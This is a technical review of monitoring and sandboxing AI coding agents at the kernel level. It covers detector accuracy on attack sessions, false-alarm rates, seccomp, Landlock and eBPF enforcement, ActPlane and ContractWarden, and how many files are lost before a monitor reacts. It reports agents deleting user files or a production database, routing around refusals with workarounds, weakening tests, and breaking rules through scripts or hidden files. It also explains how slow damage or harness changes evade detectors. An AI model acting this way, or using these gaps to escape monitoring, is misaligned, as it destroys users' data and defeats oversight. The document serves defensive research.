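| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco, default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

The kernel view beat the application view for all ten trained or prompted detectors, and combining the two views worked best for seven of them. This is fairly strong evidence that system calls add information that the agent's transcript lacks. The gain was largest for attacks that copied credentials into a log. When the training data included the same kind of attack, the average AUROC for these leaks was 0.976 with the kernel view and 0.586 with the application view, because neither the read nor the write appeared in the transcript.

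Llama's AUROC of 0.922 is probably much too high, because the text it received contained details it could memorise. These were paths in `/tmp` and network addresses, and the attacks sent their data to addresses from a few reserved ranges. When King and colleagues hid most of these addresses and paths and retrained the model, its AUROC fell to 0.759. Hiding them only during the test reduced it to 0.620. They note that hiding an address also removes useful information, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, 0.759 is the safer estimate of what a monitor could achieve elsewhere, and it is close to the 0.750 for XGBoost, which never received the addresses.

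Falco is a widely used open-source tool that checks system calls against rules written by security specialists. Its default rules did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.565 on familiar attack families and 0.572 on unfamiliar ones. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not. The rules flag programs that start a shell, read a file such as `/etc/passwd` or create a hidden file. This makes sense on a server that runs the same program for months, but Claude Code does all three in normal use. The rule against shells fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Teams that already run Falco on their servers therefore can't rely on its default rules to monitor agents.

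Harmless and malicious sessions looked alike in most respects. The median session started 7 programs in both groups, and the median number of file opens was 633 in harmless sessions and 674 in malicious ones. The groups differed only at the extremes, where the busiest 1% of harmless sessions opened files at least 7,652 times and the busiest 1% of malicious sessions at least 235,186 times. Attacks designed to exhaust the machine's resources probably explain much of that gap. A simple threshold would catch only the few busiest malicious sessions.

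The order of the calls was of little use. Four neural networks that read the raw event stream averaged an AUROC between 0.517 and 0.578 on unfamiliar attacks. A fifth network that read a summary of each session reached 0.836. Agent sessions also contain few of the repeated sequences that UNVEIL looks for.

### What ACE leaves out

ACE does not include accidents. The researchers planted something harmful in every malicious session, and none of the 12 attack types destroys a user's files. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder does not contact a suspicious server or read a credential file, so a detector trained on ACE may miss the deletion. The AUROC figures therefore do not estimate how well a monitor would catch such deletions.

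The recorded calls are also poorly suited to detecting file damage. `strace` logged `unlink` and `unlinkat` but no form of `rename` or `truncate`. The flag that empties a file on opening appears in the raw log, but the numerical features count only how many times a program opened a file. If `sed -i` replaced a thousand files, the log would show the reads and writes but not the renames that replaced the originals. The comparison of harmless and malicious sessions omits deletions and writes, so it gives no normal range for them.

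Sessions in ACE were also short, with a median of 8.8 seconds. The everyday sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues averaged 100 tool calls and could include several installations, builds and branch switches. False alarms might be much more common in sessions of that length. The detectors also judged complete sessions, so the results do not show whether they could have raised an alarm in time to save any files.

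### Detectors that fail on another harness

King and colleagues also tested whether the detectors worked on a different agent. They recorded 592 sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2 model in a small Python harness they wrote. They trained the detectors on ACE sessions with the same family of attack, then scored them on the Devstral 2 sessions.

TabPFN had the best combined result among the detectors that work with numbers, but it averaged only 0.662. For command injection and credential theft it scored 0.487 and 0.418, no better than guessing. The researchers traced the failure to one feature, the number of different paths in `/tmp`. Claude Code always writes temporary files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The Python harness keeps intermediate results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN had no examples with a count of zero, so its scores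 became unreliable.

The same kind of failure affected disk-level ransomware detectors that relied on block positions, which differ between filesystems. Here the monitor relied on a detail of the harness, and harnesses change often. An update that moved Claude Code's temporary files to another directory could make the monitor fail, even if the agent treated the user's files the same way as before.

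Other detectors did better. XGBoost averaged 0.842 and Llama 0.849, although Llama scored only 0.605 on credential theft. Qwen3-80B reached 0.998 with the combined view. That score may be partly due to the test, whose harmless sessions came from only seven tasks, such as arithmetic and code review. It is still encouraging for models that read a description of the evidence, because they can interpret an unusual value in context.

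A monitor could also learn each agent's normal behaviour separately. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this with the order of tool calls for two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles company purchasing, and achieved F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. These agents have a fixed set of tools and a regular order of steps, while a coding agent does much of its work through the shell tool. Learning a coding agent's normal behaviour would require data on the effects of its commands, and that behaviour would vary far more.

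### How many alarms would be true

As with ransomware, most alarms will be false if harmful sessions are rare enough. For example, if 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 sessions will include 100 harmful ones. A detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions will catch 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless sessions, it will raise 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms will be true, or about 1.8%.

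In general, the share of true alarms is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of harmful sessions, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. With *d* fixed at 90%, the results are as follows.

| Harmful sessions | 5% false positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% of alarms true | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
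| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody has measured the share of sessions in everyday use that are harmful, and it surely depends on the task. Results from Do and colleagues suggest that 1 in 1,000 could be far too low for sessions in which an agent reorganises files. Their figures include deletions of a single file that Git could restore, and a detector would catch far fewer than 90% of those.

The tolerable false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, someone who runs 20 agent sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day at a false positive rate of 5%, and one true alarm every eight weeks. Most people would soon stop reading the alarms, much as users in the reports switched to approving everything. If alarms interrupt the user, a reasonable target is for at least half of them to be true, which requires a false positive rate of no more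 than about 0.09%. If alarms only mark sessions for someone to check later, one true alarm in ten may be acceptable, and the limit rises to about 0.8%.

These limits apply to one decision per session. A monitor meant to stop damage has to decide much more often. If it judges each of 100 tool calls in a session separately and the errors are independent, it can raise a false alarm on only about one call in 110,000 to keep false alarms to 0.09% of sessions.

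The detectors tested on ACE are not close to this. In the sessions with tampered add-on servers, XGBoost using the combined view caught 86% of attacks at a false positive rate of up to 1%. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate is generous, because the training data included the same kinds of attack and King and colleagues set the threshold on the sessions they were testing. Confirming a false positive rate as low as 0.09% would take a much larger collection, since a detector with that rate would be expected to raise only about one false alarm in the subset's 1,140 harmless sessions.

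AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no user would accept. On the same sessions, Qwen3-80B caught 73% of attacks at a false positive rate of 7.3%. With the rate limited to 5%, it caught 0.7%, because it had given many harmless and malicious sessions the same score, so no threshold could separate them.

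## Blocking a file operation before it takes effect

If a user never wants an agent to delete anything in a photo folder, the kernel can enforce that rule by refusing the first attempt. It does not need to count deletions, apply a threshold or use training data. A detector, by contrast, has to judge whether the agent's activity looks harmful, and when harm is rare, most of its alarms are false.

A rule that blocks a file operation depends on syscall interposition, which checks a program's system call before it takes effect. The check can allow, change or refuse the call. The monitor is synchronous, meaning the program waits for the decision, so a refused deletion leaves the file intact.

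### Five ways to interpose on Linux

| Mechanism | What the check can inspect | What makes the decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | The call, its arguments and the program's memory | A separate program | Two pauses for every call |
| seccomp filter | The call's number and its arguments as plain numbers | A small filter in the kernel | Little time, but no access to paths |
| seccomp user notification | The call, its arguments and the program's memory | A separate program | A wait for that program on each selected call |
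| Landlock | The file's location and the type of access | The kernel, using rules fixed in advance | A few milliseconds at startup |
| eBPF program on an LSM hook | The kernel's own records of the process and file, and any stored history | The eBPF program | Administrator rights, and a short delay on each checked call |

ptrace is the debugging interface through which `strace` pauses other programs. A program that uses ptrace can also refuse a call, by changing the call's number to an invalid one before the kernel continues. Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), describes a sandbox called Janus that began with ptrace. Its developers later wrote their own kernel module, because ptrace had too many limitations for security work.

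A seccomp filter is a small program that a process installs for itself and its future child processes. The kernel runs the filter at each system call, so the decision is fast. But the argument to `unlink` is the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot read the text at that address. It therefore cannot refuse deletions in one folder without refusing them everywhere, and an agent that could not delete anything would fail at many ordinary builds.

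With seccomp user notification, the filter passes selected calls to a separate program, the supervisor. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel holds the calling thread while the supervisor reads the path from the calling program's memory. The supervisor can then return an error, carry out the operation itself, or let the original call continue. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) found that a small network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when both programs had a supervisor. If every file open took an extra 35 microseconds, a build that opened 100,000 files would take 3.5 seconds longer.

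Landlock lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), the program lists the types of access to control, such as writing, truncating and removing files. It then grants some of them for chosen directories and everything inside them, and the kernel refuses the rest. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and no process can lift them. A harness can apply Landlock just before it starts a shell, and the rules cover every script the shell runs.

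Landlock's rules can only grant access, which makes exceptions awkward. Write access to a project directory includes the `data/` folder inside it. To protect `data/`, the user must grant write access to each of the other folders separately, and the agent then cannot create new files at the top level of the project.

An LSM hook is a point in the kernel where a security module such as SELinux, or an eBPF program, can refuse an operation. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, the eBPF program returns 0 to allow the operation or an error value to block it. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) describes these programs as a way for privileged users to set system-wide access rules. Because an eBPF program can keep data in maps, its decision can depend on earlier events, such as whether an agent started the process.

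### The gap between check and use

A supervisor that reads a path from a program's memory can approve one file while the kernel acts on another. This does not require an attack. Suppose a clean-up program has two threads that share a memory buffer by mistake:

1. The first thread puts `build/a.o` in the buffer and calls `unlink`.
2. The kernel holds the call. The supervisor reads `build/a.o` and approves the deletion.
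3. The second thread writes `src/main.c` into the same buffer.
4. The kernel reads the path from the buffer and deletes `src/main.c`.

Garfinkel calls this an argument race. It affects paths because the kernel copies them from the program's memory only when it is about to use them. Plain numbers, such as flags, are safe because the kernel copies them at the start of the call. Because of this race, the Linux manual page warns that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions".

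A related error can occur if a signal interrupts the held call and the program then reuses the memory that contained the path. The supervisor would read unrelated bytes as if they were the path. After each read from the program's memory, the supervisor therefore has to confirm that the call is still waiting before it acts on the result.

Janus prevented argument races by copying each path into kernel memory before the check and making the kernel use that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the kernel module. The copied path can still lead to a different file if another process changes a link or moves a directory after the check. Threads can also share a current directory, so if one thread changes it, another thread's relative paths refer to a new location.

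LSM hooks avoid these problems because they run after the kernel has copied the path and found the file. For a deletion, the hook receives the kernel's object for that file, and the kernel then deletes the same object, so later changes to the buffer or the link don't affect which file is deleted. Landlock has the same protection because it uses LSM hooks.

Sandlock, a sandbox for agent commands by Wang and Zheng, avoids the gap without administrator rights. It leaves path rules to Landlock. For network connections, its supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. When a policy depends on a new program's arguments, Sandlock uses ptrace to freeze every thread and process that could change them, and refuses to start the program if it cannot. Wang and Zheng's ten checks of file, network and resource rules all gave the expected result. Sandlock added about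 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock.

The gap probably adds little risk of accidental damage, since that would take both a bug and unlucky timing. Programs that handle a refusal badly may be a more common problem. Garfinkel found several that ignored errors from security-related calls and continued as if the calls had succeeded. Scripts often do the same. Suppose an agent's script copies files to a backup folder and then deletes the originals without checking that the copy worked. A rule that blocks writes to the backup folder but allows the deletions would cause the files to be lost.

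### Rules tied to an agent

ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF programs on LSM hooks to apply rules to an agent and everything it starts. One of the paper's examples protects stored data in Cloudflare's moltworker project. It appears here with a reworded reason:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule no-delete-data:
    block unlink "/data/moltbot/**" if AGENT
    because "This folder is the live storage."
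```

When someone starts `claude`, ActPlane gives the process the label `AGENT`, and its child processes inherit the label. If a Python script that the agent runs calls `unlink` on a file under `/data/moltbot/`, the eBPF program finds the label and the matching path and returns an error before the kernel deletes the file. ActPlane then sends the agent the text after `because`.

The word `block` sets what happens when the rule matches. ActPlane has two alternatives, and the choice matters a lot for a script that would delete 500 protected files.

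| Effect | When it acts | Result for the 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| `block` | Before the operation | All survive, and the script receives errors |
| `kill` | After the operation | At least one is lost before the process ends |
| `notify` | Without stopping the operation | All are lost, and the agent receives a message |

The example rule covers only deletion, so a script could still empty the files. ActPlane can block writes with another rule, but the paper's list of hooks does not include `rename`, which programs such as `sed -i` use to replace a file.

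Zheng and colleagues took their rules from instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, in 64 popular software projects. A coding agent translated 607 of the instructions into ActPlane rules for about 3 cents each. Of the resulting clauses, 66% used `notify`, which advises the agent without stopping it, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`.

To test the system, the researchers chose 38 rules and had an agent write five work sessions, or traces, for each. The agent kept to the rule in two of the five, sometimes narrowly, and broke it in the other three through a direct tool call, a script, or a file hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The researchers replayed the 190 traces and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted an outcome as correct if the agent resumed following the rule after a violation, or if permitted work continued uninterrupted.

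| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Permitted traces disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came mostly from scripts and hidden files, where the three tool-level systems could not observe what the command did. This is good evidence for placing the check in the kernel.

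ActPlane detected nearly the same share of violations without explanations (75%) as with them (77%). The score without explanations was low because the agent complied after only 31% of detections when it received a bare error, compared with 98% when it received the reason. If the rule used `block`, the file would have survived in both cases, but an agent that does not know why a deletion failed may try to reach the same result another way.

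Explanations also had a drawback. The full system disrupted 18 of the 76 permitted traces, or 24%, and 17 of these errors came from rules that were too broad. Without explanations, the number was 1. Both versions used the same kernel engine, so mistaken explanations probably led agents to abandon work they could have finished.

Many of the rules concern working habits, such as running tests before committing code, and a language model judged the outcomes, so the 75.8% is not an estimate of how many files ActPlane would save. The researchers agreed with all the judgements they reviewed, including 50 chosen at random. A repeat with a different model gave 77.4%.

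A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks in which the user asks for something unsafe, such as wiping a system's configuration. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules that another agent had written from the task description alone. An accidental deletion would be harder to prevent this way, because the user's request would not mention it.

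### Letting a person set the limits

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, leave the choice of limits to a person. A language model may suggest a setting for each listed file or folder, but the user has to confirm it. There are three settings:

- **`allow`** adds no restriction.
- **`deny`** refuses attempts to open, create, truncate, delete or rename the file.
- **`no_egress`** lets a program use the file locally, but stops any program that has read it from sending data over the network.

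A user might choose `allow` for the project, `deny` for a photo folder and `no_egress` for a file of customer records. None of the settings makes a file read-only, so the user would need another tool, such as Landlock, to protect a reference document that the agent has to read.

To enforce `no_egress`, the kernel marks any program that reads the customer file. The mark spreads through files, as in Agent-Warden, and also through pipes. ContractWarden checks for the mark whenever a program creates a network socket, connects or sends data. The check on sending is necessary because a program may have connected before it read the file.

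This could make `no_egress` impractical for agents that use a model in the cloud. A harness usually receives a command's output through a pipe. If the agent runs `cat` on the customer file, the mark should pass from `cat` to the harness, which could then no longer contact the model. A task cannot remove its own mark, and Cui and colleagues leave a trusted removal mechanism to future work.

*ClawLess* has a similar rule against sending data after reading a sensitive file. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) express its permissions in formal logic, and a solver program checks them against general principles. One principle is that a script the agent downloads must never have more permissions than the agent. The solver can find a rule that breaks such a principle, but not a rule that protects the wrong folder.

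ClawLess enforces the rules with gVisor, which handles system calls in place of the Linux kernel, and eBPF programs that run at the entry of each call. An eBPF program at that point cannot block a call by returning an error, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how a failed check stops the call. They also report no measurements of speed or effectiveness, so ClawLess is better evidence of how to write a policy than of how to enforce one.

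Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden more thoroughly. It holds a new program before its first instruction until the rules are installed, and does not start the program if their installation fails. They ran 19 tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. For example, they checked whether a forbidden write, deletion or rename left any trace on the disk, and whether a link to a protected file could be used to get around the rule.

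These results show that ContractWarden applies its rules consistently, but the researchers designed the tests around its own features and used no real agent sessions. The prototype also stores at most 4,096 entries and lists a folder's existing contents when it installs a rule, so it would apparently reject a rule for a home photo folder with 5,000 files.

### How much the checks slow programs down

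Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. Cui and colleagues measured a far higher overhead for the same system.

| Work | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an agent's tool calls, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 1.9% | – |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 6.5% to 8.4% | – |
| File access only, on a virtual machine, measured by Cui and colleagues | 33% to 61% | 12% to 13% |
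| File access only, on a physical machine, measured by Cui and colleagues | 137% to 179% | 36% to 62% |

The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. Cui and colleagues used programs that did almost nothing except access files. An agent's task also includes computation and waiting for the model, which the checks do not slow down. If file operations take up a share *s* of the original running time and the monitor slows them by a fraction *g*, the whole task slows by

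*s* × *g*.

A task that spends 3% of its time on file operations would therefore take about 4% longer if those operations slowed by 137%.

Measurements by Zheng and colleagues support this explanation. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane, 1.24 with one rule, 6.92 with 32 rules and 13.40 with 100. One rule more than doubled the time but added only 0.66 microseconds.

The difference between the virtual and physical machines also depends on how long each takes without a monitor. In one test, the virtual machine took about 18 times as long as the physical one without a monitor, but ContractWarden added less than four times as much time on the virtual machine as on the physical one. The added time was therefore a smaller percentage of the virtual machine's total.

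ContractWarden had lower overhead than ActPlane in every test that included both, although ActPlane supports more complex rules. Most of ContractWarden's overhead came from loading its eBPF programs and tracking the task, and very little from applying the rules. In these file tests, having ContractWarden loaded slowed even a program it was not monitoring by 8% to 14%.

### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

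Restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds operating-system restrictions to an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex.

Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. The agent had full administrator rights at the open level and ran as an ordinary user at the middle level. The strictest level also limited network access to a list of approved sites, made most files outside the working folders read-only and removed further privileges.

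At the strictest level, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Some failures were unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited.

On the other 82 tasks, average success was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% for an ordinary user and 65.1% at the strictest level. About three quarters of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which coding agents on a personal computer usually lack. The file, network and remaining privilege restrictions lowered success by only another 1.8 points.

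File restrictions alone would probably disrupt agents even less. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 attempts at the strictest level. The system refused a file operation in 158 of them, or about 8%, and a network request in 500. Network requests made up 90.5% of all refused operations, partly because agents kept retrying them. But the working folders stayed writable, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a rule protected files inside the project.

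Agents rarely gave up after a refusal. Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks closely, with 100 runs of each at the strictest level, and found that the median cost roughly tripled. Almost all of the increase came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent could not download it. The agents received only ordinary error messages and did not know about the policy. ActPlane's results suggest that explaining the refusal would save some of this effort. The agents' persistence is also a reason for a rule to cover every way of destroying a file, since an agent may replace a file that it cannot delete.

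### Harmful changes to permitted files

Path rules are most useful against harm outside the project. A rule that limits deletions to the project would have prevented the accident with the file named `~`, even if nothing had detected the agent's mistake.

The agent needs permission to change files inside the project, but a path rule cannot restrict what it writes to them. For example, a rule that lets the agent edit `tests/` cannot stop it from weakening a test. Salaün explains that the kernel checks permission to write when a program opens a file, but Landlock does not check each later `write`. An LSM hook can run before each write, but the kernel gives it the file and the type of access, not the new content.

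Zheng and colleagues' study of instruction files gives an idea of how much such rules leave out. They found 1,361 instructions that required, prohibited or set conditions on an agent's actions.

| What a check would need to examine | Share of instructions |
|---|---|
| A single operation, such as a write to a protected folder | 29% |
| A sequence of operations, such as tests before a commit | 16% |
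| The content of files | 38% |
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% |

ActPlane can enforce only the 45% in the first two rows. Even these often need interpretation, because an instruction such as "never modify upstream source code" does not name the folders it covers. Someone has to supply the paths, and a mistake in them leaves files unprotected or blocks legitimate work. ContractWarden likewise protects only the files that a person has listed.

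Narrower permissions reduce the damage an agent can do. If the task is to correct one document, the user can grant write access to that document alone. But an agent fixing a bug often discovers which files it needs only while working, so a narrow rule would interrupt it repeatedly.

A path rule would also have to block both deletions of `reports/` or allow both. If it blocked them, the user who wanted to delete the folder would have to turn the rule off. It might then stay off, as delete protection did for the Cursor user who lost most of a project.

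## How much is lost before a monitor reacts

Path rules give little protection inside the project, so a monitor there has to recognise harm from a pattern, such as twenty deletions in a row. By then, those twenty files are gone. If the monitor is asynchronous, the process also keeps running until something stops it.

### The loss formula

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a process has destroyed *N* files. The process destroys *r* files a second, and *d* seconds pass between the last of those *N* operations and the moment the process halts. The number of files lost is

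*L* = *N* + *r* × *d*.

With *N* = 20, *r* = 280 and *d* = 0.5, the process destroys 20 files before the alarm and 140 after it, or 160 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10 would save 10 files, while halving the delay would save 70. The formula assumes a steady speed, and the loss cannot exceed the number of files the process can reach.

The delay begins with delivery, the time the record of the last operation takes to reach the detector. The detector then analyses the record, and a fixed policy or a person decides what to do. Finally, the monitor has to stop the process and any others that the same command started. The table shows how many files can be lost during each part of the delay at 280 files a second.

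| Part of the delay | Example | Files lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The longest wait in eAudit's batches, 16 milliseconds | 4 |
| Delivery | Nitro's longer batches, about 1.2 seconds | 336 |
| Analysis | One decision in Python, 0.17 milliseconds | 0.05 |
| Analysis | A detector that decides every five seconds, up to 5.2 seconds | 1,456 |
| Decision | A person who responds after 1.4 minutes | 23,520 |
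| Stopping | A background program that halts the process, assumed to take 50 milliseconds | 14 |

The 5.2 seconds for the disk-level detector by Reategui and colleagues are measured from the start of encryption, so they include the time before the alarm and no separate *N* needs to be added. The 1.4 minutes are the median time that Zhu and colleagues recorded between an agent's last action and the user's next message. Someone who received an alarm might react faster, but might also be away from the computer. A monitor that relies on a person's judgment should therefore pause the process before asking.

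Half a second is a plausible total for an automatic system. *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports an average detection latency below 100 milliseconds across six ransomware variants, and 400 to 500 milliseconds when training does not reward early predictions. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) defines latency as the time from the start of the attack to its detection, and describes it as proportional to the number of files affected. That matches the formula if the attack runs at a steady speed, but this latency excludes the time needed to stop the process.

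### Encryption and deletion speeds

The rate of 280 files a second comes from a 2022 test by the security company Splunk, described in *Gone in 52 Seconds and 42 Minutes*. Splunk ran ten samples from each of ten ransomware families on four Windows configurations, 400 runs in all. In each run, the ransomware had to encrypt 98,561 files, such as PDF and Word documents, totaling 53 GB. LockBit had the fastest median time, 5 minutes 50 seconds, which is about 280 files or 150 MB a second. The slowest family, Mespinoza, took almost two hours.

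The ransomware and the machines are more than four years old, and there seems to be no comparable test from 2025 or 2026. The files averaged about half a megabyte. Source code files are usually much smaller, so ransomware could probably encrypt more of them per second.

Deletion can be far faster because the program doesn't have to read or write the files' content. The agent that followed Windows junctions into live files deleted about 468 files a second, based on the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. In the blog post *a billion files* (2020), `rm -rf` deleted a billion empty files from an ext4 filesystem in 18,647 seconds, or about 53,600 a second. This test gives only a rough idea of how fast a plain Linux command can delete files. The author calls it "entirely unscientific", and files with content take longer to delete because the filesystem has to release their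 disk space.

Faster storage allows even faster deletion. *SplitFS* (2019) measured 8.6 microseconds for one `unlink` call on ext4 with persistent memory. At that speed, a single thread could delete up to about 116,000 files a second.

The next table applies the formula to these rates, with *N* = 20 and *d* = 0.5 throughout.

| Activity | Files per second | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mespinoza, median run | 14 | 27 |
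| LockBit, median run | 280 | 160 |
| LockBit, fastest sample | 396 | 218 |
| The agent's clean-up script on Windows | 468 | 254 |
| `rm -rf` on empty files | 53,600 | 26,820 |

At the last of these rates, a folder of 5,000 files would be empty in less than a tenth of a second. The detector would raise its alarm after 20 deletions, but the monitor would stop the process too late to save any of the remaining files. An asynchronous monitor that works well against ransomware could therefore fail completely against an ordinary deletion.

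A synchronous block removes *r* × *d* from the loss, because the process has to wait for a decision before its next operation. The loss would then be 20 files in every row of the table, because the detector still needs *N* operations to recognise the pattern. Most of CryptoDrop's median loss of 10 files came from *N*. A path rule has an *N* of zero, while lowering a detector's threshold to reduce *N* causes more false alarms.

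*ranDecepter* reduces the loss by intercepting file calls on Windows, where it can report success to a suspicious program without carrying out the deletion or overwrite. This kept every original file intact for 895 of 1,134 ransomware samples. A small group of samples that only ranDecepter's entropy check recognised still destroyed seven files on average. If such a system misjudged an agent's editor, the editor would report that it had saved work that never reached the disk.

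The type of detector also affects *N*. In *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System*, Begovic and colleagues compared fixed rules with a trained model. The rules blocked encryption sooner and after fewer bytes, but the model handled unfamiliar programs better.

### Machine learning inside the kernel

Brodzik and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by running the entire detector as an eBPF program. They assumed an attacker who controls a developer's account without administrator rights and may use scripts and ordinary system tools. A coding agent is in a similar position, apart from the malicious intent.

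Their detector uses the counts of file operations described earlier, directory listings, and two measures of the data that a process writes. These are entropy and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the frequencies of byte values are from the even spread expected of random data.

The researchers built two models. The first is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a process has renamed more than a certain number of files. The tree has 97 nodes, stored in the kernel as arrays. For each question, the arrays hold the feature to test, a threshold, and the numbers of the two possible next nodes. The eBPF program starts at the first node, compares the feature with the threshold, moves to one of the two next nodes, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. A tree of this size needs at most 48 comparisons.

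The second model is a neural network with 12 inputs, eight hidden units and one output, or 113 parameters. Such networks usually end with a sigmoid function, which turns the output into a probability. Brodzik and colleagues left it out because a higher output always means a higher probability, so the program can compare the output with a threshold directly.

In the test, one virtual machine ran a database application while another sent it requests to read, write and delete random files. The researchers ran Linux ransomware with and without this traffic, sometimes running several samples at once. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmless and malicious activity.

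| Model | Version | Macro F1 | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Python | 0.997 | 167.2 microseconds |
| Decision tree | C | 0.998 | 0.82 microseconds |
| Decision tree | eBPF | 0.998 | 0.12 microseconds |
| Neural network | Python | 0.953 | 95.0 microseconds |
| Neural network | C | 0.965 | 1.06 microseconds |
| Neural network | eBPF | 0.974 | 0.22 microseconds |

The eBPF tree was about seven times as fast as the C version and 1,450 times as fast as the Python version. The researchers attribute the gap between C and eBPF to the time it takes to send data out of the kernel and return the result. Each version processed different live events, so the neural network's higher F1 score in eBPF probably doesn't mean that running in the kernel improves accuracy.

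These times are impressive, but at 280 files a second, the formula gives a loss of only 0.05 files even during the Python tree's decision. At 53,600 deletions a second, the loss would be nine files, although Python would also build up a backlog. The main advantage of a model in the kernel is that it does not depend on a separate reader. It could also produce a result in time for an LSM hook to refuse the next operation. Brodzik and colleagues measured accuracy and processing time, but not how many files the detector saved.

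The accuracy figures are less certain than the timings. All the harmless activity came from one traffic simulator, and the researchers recommend testing with others. The paper also reports 10 ransomware samples but lists 12 families. The data includes no dependency installations or branch switches, so a model trained on it could have a much higher false alarm rate on a coding agent.

### Harm in a single operation

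A single `open` call with the truncate flag can empty a database file of hundreds of gigabytes before the count of lost files rises. The formula counts this as one lost file, though it may be the most important file on the machine. A detector could not treat every truncation as an emergency, because many programs truncate a file each time they save it.

A synchronous check could use file size, for example by blocking the truncation of any file above 1 GB unless the same agent session had created it. This would protect a large database without interrupting most edits, but it would not protect a small, irreplaceable file such as an encryption key.

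File rules give little protection when the agent sends its command to a database server. One `DROP TABLE` statement deletes a table and all its records, but a monitor that counts files deleted by the agent's own processes records none. In July 2026, according to SecurityLab's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. As in the PocketOS case, the permissions on the database or cloud account have to protect against this kind of mistake.

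### Damage that stays below the threshold

A detector can also miss damage that happens slowly. If it raises an alarm at *N* files within *T* seconds, a process that stays below *N*/*T* files a second never triggers it. With a threshold of 20 files in 10 seconds, an agent could ruin one file a second, or 3,600 an hour, without an alarm.

Agents can easily work this slowly. An agent asked to correct several hundred documents might open each one in turn and replace part of the text with an invented summary. Each tool call would change one file, and several seconds would pass before the next. In the sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, the median number of tool calls was 25, but 1% of sessions had at least 1,438, enough for such an error to reach hundreds of files.

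Counting over the whole session would eventually catch this, but harmless changes would also add up, as they did for Excel in the CryptoDrop tests. The monitor could reduce false alarms by counting only files that existed before the session and whose current content is not in Git. If an agent ruins one file a minute, it ruins only ten more during a ten-minute delay after the alarm, so a slow but careful check of the content would be more useful than a fast count.

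Damage that continues for a long time can still happen fast enough to reach a monitor's threshold. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that its delete command had erased the source code of a web application and had been running for more than 16 minutes. If that account is accurate and the deletions came fast enough to reach the threshold, a monitor would have had ample time to stop the command.

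### The pause between tool calls

Ransomware runs continuously until it finishes or something stops it, but an agent pauses after each round of tool calls while the model generates the next request. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, generation took a median of 5.7 seconds, and 10% of generations took more than 22.2 seconds. Tool calls took a median of 0.3 seconds, although 10% took more than 13.6 seconds.

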